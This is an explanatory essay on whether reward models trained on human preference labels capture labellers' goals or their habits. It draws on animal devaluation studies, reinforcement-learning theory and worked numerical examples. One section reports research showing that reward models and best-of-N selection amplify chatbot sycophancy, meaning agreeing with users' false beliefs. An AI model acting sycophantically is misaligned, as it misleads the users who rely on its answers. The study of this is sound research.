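# Do Preference-Trained Reward Models Capture Goal-Directed Values or Habitual Responses?

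## What reward models learn, and what makes a choice goal-directed or habitual

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs. To build one, developers show a person two answers to the same request, record which one the person picks, and repeat this thousands of times. They train the reward model to predict these picks, then use its scores to train another model, usually a chatbot, or to select among that model's outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

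Psychologists call a choice goal-directed when a person or animal weighs what it will bring about and what that result is worth now. They call it habitual when the person or animal responds to a familiar cue in the usual way, whatever the response now achieves. Both kinds of choice look the same in the record of a single pick. But a reward model trained on goal-directed picks might learn something about what people want from an answer, while one trained on habitual picks might learn which features people have got used to picking.

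### From a choice to a score

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

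The people who compare answers, called labellers, typically see two at a time and mark their preference on a scale. A five-point scale, for instance, runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The eight-point scale used in some early work has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Most developers discard the strength of the judgement before training and keep only its direction. The resulting preference label records which of the two outputs the labeller chose. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

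To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. From this difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the labeller picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the labeller picked B, it is about 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large. If there are many labellers and 73 in 100 pick A, the scores settle at a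 difference of about 1.

In practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score. It takes in the request and one answer. A score difference of 1 means that people pick A over B about 73% of the time. Neither the model's input nor the formula includes the labeller's reasons for choosing.

### Where human labels still enter

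Developers no longer rely only on RLHF for reward. For mathematics and code, they can often check answers automatically and reward correct ones. For many other tasks, they can ask another AI model to judge. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

Even when an AI model judges the answers, that model has often been trained on human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning about two answers before it scores them. The training data combined HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, with comparisons from the public website Arena and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mix for the RLHF stage of a longer training process. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which evaluates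 websites, uses an off-the-shelf language model both to predict human preferences and to check correctness. It also uses a Bradley–Terry reward model for the preferences alone. This second model can be more accurate and cheaper to run if there is enough data from the same domain.

People outside the companies don't know how much human data goes into the latest commercial models. Lambert offers a rule of thumb for why developers still pay for it, which is that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic data is low-noise and high-bias. Habit would matter for the "low-bias" part, because a large dataset averages out labellers' random slips but not a habit that most of them share.

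### The devaluation test

The classic way to tell goal-directed choices from habitual ones comes from work on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether they pressed or not. They then made one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered food. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

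The control group matters because illness alone might make a rat press less. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. Withholding food during the test matters even more. If presses had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat could only cut back by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever yields pellets and that pellets are bad. In this method, called outcome devaluation, researchers make an outcome worthless after training, then check without feedback whether the animal stops the behaviour that earned it.

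According to Drummond and Niv's primer, *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, rats with moderate training (for example, four daily sessions) press a lever less after the food it delivers is devalued, while rats with extensive training (fifteen sessions) keep pressing for food they no longer want. Researchers in this field call that persistence "habitual". It has been difficult to produce the same effect in people in a laboratory.

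A choice that persists after devaluation is evidence of habit only if the devaluation took effect. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. After one pairing of the sugar with illness, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first, which looks like a habit at the start of the chain. When the experimenters brought the sugar back as a reward, the rats soon reduced both actions. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test reduced the first action too, which suggests that some of the earlier rats had not yet found out how bad the sugar had become.

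### Cached values and value-free habits

Computer science draws much the same contrast between model-based and model-free algorithms. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define model-based algorithms as those that use an internal model of the environment, which represents how states lead to one another and how rewarding each one is. A model-free algorithm has no model of these transitions. It learns from interaction how much reward to expect from each action and stores the result. "Value" here means predicted reward and does not directly concern human values in the moral sense. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complain that this double meaning confuses discussion of RLHF.

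Take a commuter who can turn left to a bakery or right to a fruit stall. Bread is worth 10 to this person and fruit 6. A model-based learner stores the facts: left leads to the bakery, the bakery has bread, bread is worth 10. A model-free learner stores only "left: 10" and "right: 6", and updates the number after each trip by a fraction of the surprise,

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the stored value of the turn just taken, $r$ is the reward received and $\eta$ is the learning rate. (With longer sequences of actions, $r$ also includes the value of wherever the action leads.) One morning the commuter hears that the bakery has closed. The model-based learner puts the value of the bakery at 0 and turns right the same day. The model-free learner still has "left: 10". With a learning rate of 0.1, the number falls to 9 after one wasted trip, then 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, and only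 then does the commuter turn right.

A number like "left: 10" is a cached value, stored from past reward and reused without recalculation. As Drummond and Niv explain, the news about the bakery cannot correct it, because a model-free learner keeps no record of which part of the total came from bread. But the learner can decide with far less computation, because it compares two stored numbers instead of simulating two futures.

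Many researchers treat model-free learning as the mechanism of habit, but Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue in *Habits without Values* that habits, as psychologists traditionally understood them, involve no estimate of reward. In their computational model, repeating an action in a situation strengthens it directly, regardless of the outcome. Each of the commuter's wasted trips therefore strengthens a value-free habit of turning left, even though it lowers the cached value that a model-free learner would assign to that turn. The value-free habit fades only after something else, such as deliberate choice, has made the commuter turn right often enough.

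Habits also form when the habit system copies choices that the goal-directed system has made often, as Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe in a later chapter, *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. It then makes the same choices without deliberation. Some evidence from people supports the role of repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports, from computational modelling, that habit strength grew with the number of past repetitions and did not depend on reward. Not everyone accepts the distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, for example, presents habits as goal-driven behaviour that adjusts slowly because people attend less to its consequences.

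Cached values and value-free habits are hard to tell apart in a devaluation test, because the old choice continues at first under both. The difference could be large for labelling. A cached value forms only if there is some reward, such as a supervisor's approval or agreement with other labellers, whereas a value-free habit can form from a long series of similar choices alone.

### The same test for a labeller

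Suppose a labeller compares two answers to a question about resetting a router, one with bulleted steps and one in plain paragraphs, and picks the bullets. The labeller may have judged that separate steps would be easier to follow while working on the router, or may have picked them out of habit because bulleted answers have usually been the right choice. Either reason produces the same label. But suppose the user adds that a phone will read the answer aloud, and the paragraphs are easier to follow by ear. A goal-directed labeller, who chooses by what the layout does for the user, will switch to the paragraphs, while a habitual one will still pick the bullets.

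The parallel with the rats is imperfect. A rat presses the same lever every day, while a labeller hardly ever sees the same pair twice, so a labelling habit would have to attach to recurring features like bullets or length. Labelling is also always a choice between two options. Drummond and Niv note that animals choosing between actions with different outcomes stay goal-directed for longer than animals with a single lever, which gives some reason to expect less habit in labellers than in overtrained rats. A labeller who picks bullets because reviewers approve such labels, and who would stop if the reviewers stopped approving them, is also goal-directed, even though the goal is not the user's.

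A label given quickly is not necessarily habitual. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, Delamater describes rats that practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. On a global measure of performance, both groups were still goal-directed after devaluation, although extended practice changed how devaluation affected the timing of their movements. A practised labeller may likewise judge quickly and still judge by results.

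Whether a choice is habitual is a separate question from whether it is biased. A labeller who sincerely believes that longer answers help everybody will favour length, but will drop that preference on learning that this user wants one line. The labeller's original preference is goal-directed, though it rests on a false belief. A habit can also be right nearly all the time, and often that is why it formed.

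Inconsistency is also different from habit, and confusing these two would do the most damage. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no settled preference, because people answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot. They list stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference, but a strong habit is also stable. A labeller who always picks bulleted answers out of habit will pick them again next month, so repeating the question can reveal a missing opinion but will tend to make a habit look like a genuine preference.

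### The labeller and the reward model

Knowing whether a labeller chose out of habit does not settle whether the finished reward model changes its scores when the user's goal changes, because the model is a piece of software, separate from the person who labelled its data.

Labellers might weigh the user's needs every time but only see requests from people reading on a screen. Bullets help these people, so the labellers pick bullets. A reward model can fit all these labels by giving bullets a high score, and it may then do the same for the user who is listening. Its scores would not reflect the change of goal, even though none of the labellers chose habitually.

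Conversely, habits can depend closely on context. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who walks home without thinking and still turns at the correct corner. A labeller might once have worked out that bullets suit requests containing "how do I" and paragraphs suit requests that mention reading aloud, and now pick each by habit. A reward model trained on those labels could correctly score bullets higher for the first kind of request and paragraphs higher for the second, even though no labeller was thinking about users any more.

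To test whether a labeller's choice is goal-directed, one has to change what an answer is worth and observe the person's next choice before any feedback arrives. To test a reward model, one can keep the two answers fixed, rewrite the goal in the request, and check whether the gap between their scores changes.

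## What goal-directed and habitual labels would each do to a learned reward

Few labellers probably choose purely by goal or purely by habit. A labeller might care mostly about correctness but still favour long answers out of habit, because long answers have usually been the right choice. A reward model trained on this person's labels would learn both preferences as a single score.

### A mixture of goal and habit

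The formula below is a made-up illustration, not a finding about real labellers. Suppose each answer has a goal value $G$, for how well it serves the labeller's current goal, and a habit strength $H$, for how strongly its features trigger the labeller's usual pick. A weight $w$ between 0 (pure goal) and 1 (pure habit) sets the balance, and $b$ sets how consistently the labeller follows the result. The log-odds of picking A, meaning the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B, are

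$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = b\,[(1-w)(G_A - G_B) + w(H_A - H_B)]$$

Let A be a short, correct answer and B a long, wrong one. A has a goal value of 2 and B of 0, while A has a habit strength of 0 and B of 3. With $b = 1$, the labeller picks the correct answer this often:

| Weight of habit, $w$ | Log-odds of picking A | Share of picks for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 68% |
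| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | −3 | 5% |

Habit overtakes the goal at $w = 0.4$, where the two terms cancel (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3).

With unlimited labels, a flexible enough Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score difference equal to these log-odds. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same property in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes how a population chooses, the best-fitting reward reproduces those choices exactly, including any bias. So at $w = 0.25$ the reward model puts A ahead by 0.75 instead of 2, and at $w = 0.5$ it gives the wrong answer the higher score.

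More labels don't help. Ten labels at $w = 0.5$ might favour A by luck, but with a million, A's share will almost certainly be about 38%. More labellers help only if their habits differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) likewise argues that averaging doesn't remove a persistent bias in one direction among labellers under stress, even when each works independently. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it and reports no data, but the arithmetic also applies to a shared habit.

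The formula adds habit to goal in every choice. Miller and colleagues similarly use a weighted combination of goal-directed values and habit strengths to select each action in their simulations, but their weight changes as habits grow. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, also argue that both kinds of value contribute to a single decision. In the rival models they discuss, an arbiter gives control to either the habitual or the goal-directed system.

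With an arbiter, a labeller might pick purely by habit on a fraction $w$ of pairs and purely by goal on the rest. One would then average the probabilities instead of the log-odds, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do for their labeller states. A's share would be 67% at $w = 0.25$ and 46% at $w = 0.5$, with B overtaking A at about $w = 0.46$. The Bradley–Terry model would also no longer fit exactly. If a third answer C were halfway between A and B in both goal value and habit strength, then at $w = 0.5$ the choices between A and C and between C and B would together imply that A should score 0.35 below B, while direct choices between A and B would imply 0.14.

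### Separating the parts

We cannot work out $w$ from the 68% alone. That percentage corresponds to log-odds of 0.75, which fit the labeller in the example, with $w = 0.25$. They also fit a purely goal-directed labeller who thinks A is slightly better than B, and a purely habitual labeller with a mild habit of picking short answers. All three pick A 68% of the time, so even a million more judgements of such pairs under the same instructions would not distinguish them.

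An analyst could use many different pairs to estimate separate weights for length and correctness. But those weights wouldn't show why labellers made their choices, since a labeller may pick long answers because users seem to want detail, rather than out of habit. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, acknowledges that answer style can sway the votes it collects and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference.

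A known change of goal helps distinguish goal-directed from habitual labelling. Suppose the company now wants examples of convincing mistakes, perhaps to train a fact-checker, and tells labellers to pick the answer that serves this purpose better. The goal difference between A and B goes from 2 to −2, but habits have had no time to change. A purely goal-directed labeller's rate of picking A falls from 88% to 12%. At $w = 0.25$ it falls from 68% to 10%, and a purely habitual labeller's rate stays at 5%. The three rates are now similar because habit and goal both favour B, so the labellers can be told apart only by comparing these choices with their earlier ones.

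At $w = 0.25$ the log-odds drop from 0.75 to −2.25, a fall of 3. The habit term is the same before and after, so it cancels. The fall must therefore equal $b(1-w)$ times 4, the change in goal difference. This gives $b(1-w) = 0.75$ but leaves $w$ undetermined. A labeller with $b = 1.5$, $w = 0.5$ and a habit difference of −1 would make the same choices in both conditions. Habit strength has no natural unit, so a weak habit with a large weight can't be distinguished from a strong habit with a small one.

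This may not matter much for repairing a reward. A developer who wants to remove the habit needs the whole term $bw(H_A - H_B)$, which the two measurements give as 0.75 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.75. But that result also includes anything else the new instruction doesn't change, such as a steady wish to finish quickly. A labeller who missed the new instruction would also look habitual, like the rats that hadn't yet found out how bad the sugar had become.

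### What the two kinds of habit would carry over

$H$ could stand for a cached value or for a value-free habit. If it is a cached value, the learned reward reflects whatever used to earn approval. Suppose reviewers once approved when labellers picked long answers, but the company now wants short ones. Labellers may keep picking long answers for a while, like the commuter who still turns left to the closed bakery.

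If labellers choose by value-free habit, the learned reward will be higher for whatever they often picked, whether or not they approved of it. For example, if the better of two chatbots in an early batch happened to write longer answers, labellers who judged only by correctness would repeatedly pick the longer answer, and might keep doing so in later batches. Value-free habits and cached values also differ on rare features. If refusals of dangerous requests come up once in several hundred pairs, but reviewers check those pairs strictly, a labeller might have a high cached value for refusing but hardly any value-free habit of picking refusals.

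In one simulation, Miller and colleagues rewarded action A half the time and action B never, then swapped the reward rates after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the simulated learner soon valued B more, but the value-free habit did not switch to B until long after the swap. If labellers behave anything like this, the labels collected just after a company changes its guidelines would be among the most misleading.

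The two processes may also work together. In mice learning to respond to sounds, one dopamine signal reinforces repeated associations regardless of value, according to *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. This signal could not support reward-guided learning alone, but it consolidated stable associations when paired with the signal for reward. Labellers are very different from mice, but a labelling habit that formed this way would begin by copying approved choices and only later go wrong.

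Real preference data contain at least one bias that resembles a habit. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that labellers systematically favour familiar text, and links this to mode collapse, the loss of variety in a chatbot's answers after training. In a summary of the work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that even a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation would not prevent the collapse, because the bias is already in the data. But favouring familiar text is different from repeating one's own past picks, because a labeller can do it on the first day of the job.

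### How goal-directed labels distort the reward

A goal-directed labeller may have a different goal from the user's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the company as an employer that cannot directly observe how carefully a labeller works, when careful work takes the labeller more effort. The model predicts that labellers who are not monitored will save effort by labelling at random.

Random labels do limited damage to a learned reward. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%. If a fifth of the labels from a purely goal-directed labeller were coin flips, A's share would fall from 88% to 80% and its lead in score from 2 to 1.4, but A would stay ahead. A labeller can also save effort in ways that aren't random, such as choosing the longer answer, which takes only a glance to identify. Even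 if the labeller did this on purpose, the labels would tilt the reward towards length just as a habit would.

Quality checks change the labeller's aim, but the new aim may not match the user's. Golden questions are pairs for which the company already has an answer key, and a labeller who wants to pass them will try to guess which response the key's writer chose.

Goal-directed labels also go out of date. When the goal reverses, the labeller's next pick changes, but last month's labels are still in the dataset. A reward model trained on them still scores A higher by 2, unless the new goal appears in the request and the training data include requests like it. Even perfectly goal-directed labels therefore produce something like a cached value, which doesn't change until somebody collects new labels. That value also includes any mistakes labellers made about what an answer would do for the user.

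### How optimisation enlarges a small habit

When developers train a chatbot on the scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal outcome of this training,

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation.

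For example, two answers might be equally good and at first equally likely, but one is longer. With $w = 0.1$ and a habit difference of 3, the longer one scores 0.3 higher, and labellers pick it 57% of the time. The trained chatbot also gives the longer answer 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but 95% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

In best-of-N selection, developers sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. If half the candidates are long, and every long one scores even slightly higher than the otherwise equal short ones, the highest-scoring of eight answers is long 99.6% of the time.

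Optimisation also amplifies the goal's contribution to the reward, not just the habit's. In the main example at $w = 0.25$, the correct answer is still 0.75 ahead, so optimising harder makes it more common. A small habit does the most harm where the labeller's goal barely distinguishes the answers. Shapira and colleagues' general rule is that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the original chatbot's answers. If the original chatbot almost never writes long, wrong answers, there is little to amplify.

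Because of the exponential, the highest scores count for more as $\beta$ grows. Suppose nine out of ten long answers beat the short ones 60% of the time, while the tenth contains dangerous advice and wins only 1% of the time. The long answers score about 0.09 lower on average than the short ones, so very weak optimisation makes long answers slightly rarer. At $\beta = 1$, the dangerous answer has nearly disappeared, but the other nine have become common enough that long answers as a group are more common than before optimisation.

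Shapira and colleagues tested their analysis on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They added user pressure to factual questions, such as a tentative wrong suggestion or "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N candidate answers. Increasing the number of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where the correcting answers had scored higher.

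The experiment supports the amplification mechanism but does not show that the tilt comes from habit. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake, and both explanations are compatible with goal-directed choice. The analysis applies to a tilt from any source. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, which no real training run has.

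### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that developers often train an algorithm to predict behaviour when they want to know the mental state behind it. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has decided to keep just a few small bags. The owner always finishes them, so the pantry orders bigger bags, and then more of them. With more data, the pantry could predict the owner's eating better and still get no closer to what the owner wants.

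Labellers judge on behalf of other people, so temptation hardly affects their judgements. They are more like the experts in the same paper. An algorithm trained on baseball umpires' calls would learn the rounded strike zone that umpires enforce rather than the rectangle in the rulebook. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm automating medical judgements that accounts for this fatigue. Preference datasets have a similar gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets usually don't record how long labellers had been working or what they had seen before.

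In an audit of Facebook, the News Feed algorithm ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or, in India, another religion, even after the auditors allowed for users' interest in the content. In a survey, the same users valued posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a decision people make more deliberately, did not show the pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that users' automatic responses contributed to the bias. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

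They also concede that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when the environment is predictable and people have had practice. An experienced labeller might catch more invented sources by quickly distrusting a certain kind of reference than by reasoning slowly. Removing the habit term would then make the reward worse, so a developer needs to know both how large a habit is and whether it still serves users.

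Developers may still be able to make progress despite this argument. For example, people click on the top search result partly because of its position. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking and improved the rankings without a complete theory of what searchers want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small, expensive dataset to learn how to interpret a large, cheap one. For preference labels, the small dataset could be pairs judged before and after a known change of goal.

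Estimating choices outside the range of the data still requires a model of how habit affects them. Suppose a company somehow knew that it had collected labels at $w = 0.25$ and $w = 0.5$, and wanted to estimate what labellers would choose with no habit. In the example, A's shares are 68% and 38%. Extending a straight line through the log-odds to $w = 0$ gives A a share of 88%, while extending one through the percentages gives 98%.

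### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete observation of a person's behaviour is not enough to infer what they want. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. Every possible reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same behaviour. The easiest such planner to write down ignores $R$ and always produces the observed behaviour.

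When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't rule out some absurd explanations: the person wants nothing and just acts this way, wants to do exactly what they do, or wants the opposite and always fails. A short program can construct each of these from the behaviour itself, so none is much more complex than the simplest possible explanation. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the wants are reversed and the planner works against them. The labeller who picks the correct answer 88% of the time might want users to be misinformed and usually fail to pick the answer that would misinform them.

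Changing the goal does not remove this ambiguity, because it only gives the experimenter more behaviour to observe. The labeller who wants to misinform could also go from 88% to 12%. To calculate $b(1-w)$, the experimenter has to assume that labellers want roughly what the instructions ask for, and that the change moved the goal difference from 2 to −2. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that nobody can deduce them from observations alone.

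Their claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a weaker part of their case, because they support it with qualitative arguments and state it as a conjecture. Human biases are intricate, but so is the behaviour they produce, and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Even then, the mirror image would remain, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

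The best reply is that labelling requires only modest assumptions. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves attribute to shared assumptions. Few people would take the secret misinformer seriously. The company also writes the labellers' instructions, so it knows more about the intended goal than someone watching a stranger would.

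Modest assumptions still leave practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds specific false beliefs and biases into the inference, and finds that a few actions are often consistent with several sets of preferences, although the method can estimate how plausible each explanation is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn people's biases from tasks where the reward is known, which is close to what a change-of-goal test would provide. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but the method needed a neural network as its planner, and the harm from this far outweighed the benefit, compared with using an exact planner that made slightly wrong assumptions about human rationality. This result may be too pessimistic for preference labels, because a single choice between two answers should be much easier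 to model than a plan.

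## Whether labellers compare rewards, regrets or expected futures

Even a goal-directed labeller has to decide how far ahead to look. This is easiest to see when people compare short clips of a robot or a simulated vehicle instead of text. A clip usually stops in the middle of a task, so a labeller can judge it by what has happened so far or by where it seems to be heading. If developers are wrong about which of these labellers are judging, they may learn the wrong reward even from sensible labels.

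### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose a clip passes through the situations, or states, $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, and the vehicle takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward for that step, meaning how good the step is in itself. On the simplest account, labellers compare partial return, the reward collected during the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Most research on learning rewards from clips assumes that labellers prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this assumption with an example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial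 return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

They propose that labellers compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that the vehicle could collect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

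The first term is the reward that was possible at the start of the clip. The bracket contains the reward the vehicle has collected plus the reward still possible at the end of the clip. Labellers prefer the clip with less regret. When luck plays a part, regret is based on the expected result of each decision, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

On a third account, labellers compare bootstrapped return, the reward so far plus what they expect to follow:

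$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V(s_T)$ has no asterisk because it is the labeller's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a related version in which the labeller expects the vehicle to keep behaving roughly as it has. It argues that people may not know the best possible behaviour, in which case they can't judge regret.

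All three accounts put the difference between two clips' totals into the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula. They differ only in what goes into the total.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The test used a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, while coins added $1 and roadblocks took $1 away. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of 143 people, the researchers dropped 58 who did badly on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, leaving 50 people and 1,812 choices.

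Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual choices well. The reported losses of 0.573 for regret and 0.620 for partial return correspond to typical probabilities of about 56% and 54% for the option people chose, compared with 50% for guessing.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the reward during the clip and the value of the final state. Scaled so that reward has a weight of 1, the results can be set beside the weights that each account requires:

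| | Value at start | Reward during clip | Value at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct expectations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Participants | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the future almost as much weight as the reward already collected, which is strong evidence against partial return. The weight they gave the starting state was about halfway between the weights it would have under bootstrapped return and under regret.

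This does not show that participants worked out the future each time they chose. They had driven the van on the same map, and might have learned that moves towards the destination are good. Neither the map nor the payoffs changed during the experiment, so cached values could have produced much the same choices. The 50 people who remained were also probably more careful than a typical pool of labellers.

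The researchers then learned one reward under each assumption, worked out the best driving for each reward, and scored that driving by the true payoffs. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is no better than random moves. With all the data, both rewards led to near-perfect driving. With only about 18 to 90 choices, the reward learned by assuming regret did so more often.

The largest difference came from the first batch of 1,437 choices, where partial return scored −12.7 and regret 0.999. In that batch, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so adding the same amount to the reward for every move would not change any comparison. But this can turn a penalty per move into a bonus, and the van will then avoid arriving so that it can keep collecting the bonus. Partial return's score recovered once the researchers added clips that ended early.

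The rewards learned under the two assumptions showed no statistically significant difference when tried on 100 other maps with the same payoffs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that regret describes how people compare options than that assuming regret produces better rewards.

Regret-based labels can still carry more information in principle. Suppose a gamble either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances, and the safe option yields 0. A labeller who compares partial return without error ranks a winning gamble first, the safe option second and a losing gamble third, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is only worth taking if the prize is above 10. A labeller who compares regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

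### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people compare regret but developers assume partial return, what does the learner end up with? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, answer with a quantity called the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s_t,a_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a_t$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its steps' advantages with the sign reversed, so a labeller who prefers less regret also prefers a higher total advantage.

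A learner that assumes partial return fits one number to each step so that the totals explain the labels. When the labels are based on regret, those numbers are the advantages, which the learner then uses as if they were rewards.

This is harmless if the learner gets the advantages exactly right and the environment stays the same. The highest possible total from any state is then 0, reached only by taking the best action every time, which is also optimal under the true reward. Training can even be faster, because the score for each step immediately shows whether a better action was available. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why assuming partial return works so well in practice, even though the assumption describes people poorly.

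Real estimates contain errors, and even small ones can matter. If the learned scores for some round trip add up to more than 0, an agent can repeat the trip forever and never finish its task. If every round trip adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to end the task even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the scores with taking the action that has the highest learned advantage in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the round-trip totals correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those 75. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

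### Two routes to the same house

A learned advantage can also fail when the environment changes, even if it was estimated perfectly. Suppose a robot can reach a house through a park in 3 steps or along a canal in 5, and every step has a reward of −1. At the fork, the best possible total reward is −3. Turning towards the canal leads to a total of −5, so its advantage is −5 − (−3) = −2, while turning towards the park has an advantage of 0. The later steps on both routes also have an advantage of 0, because by then the robot can do no better than carry on.

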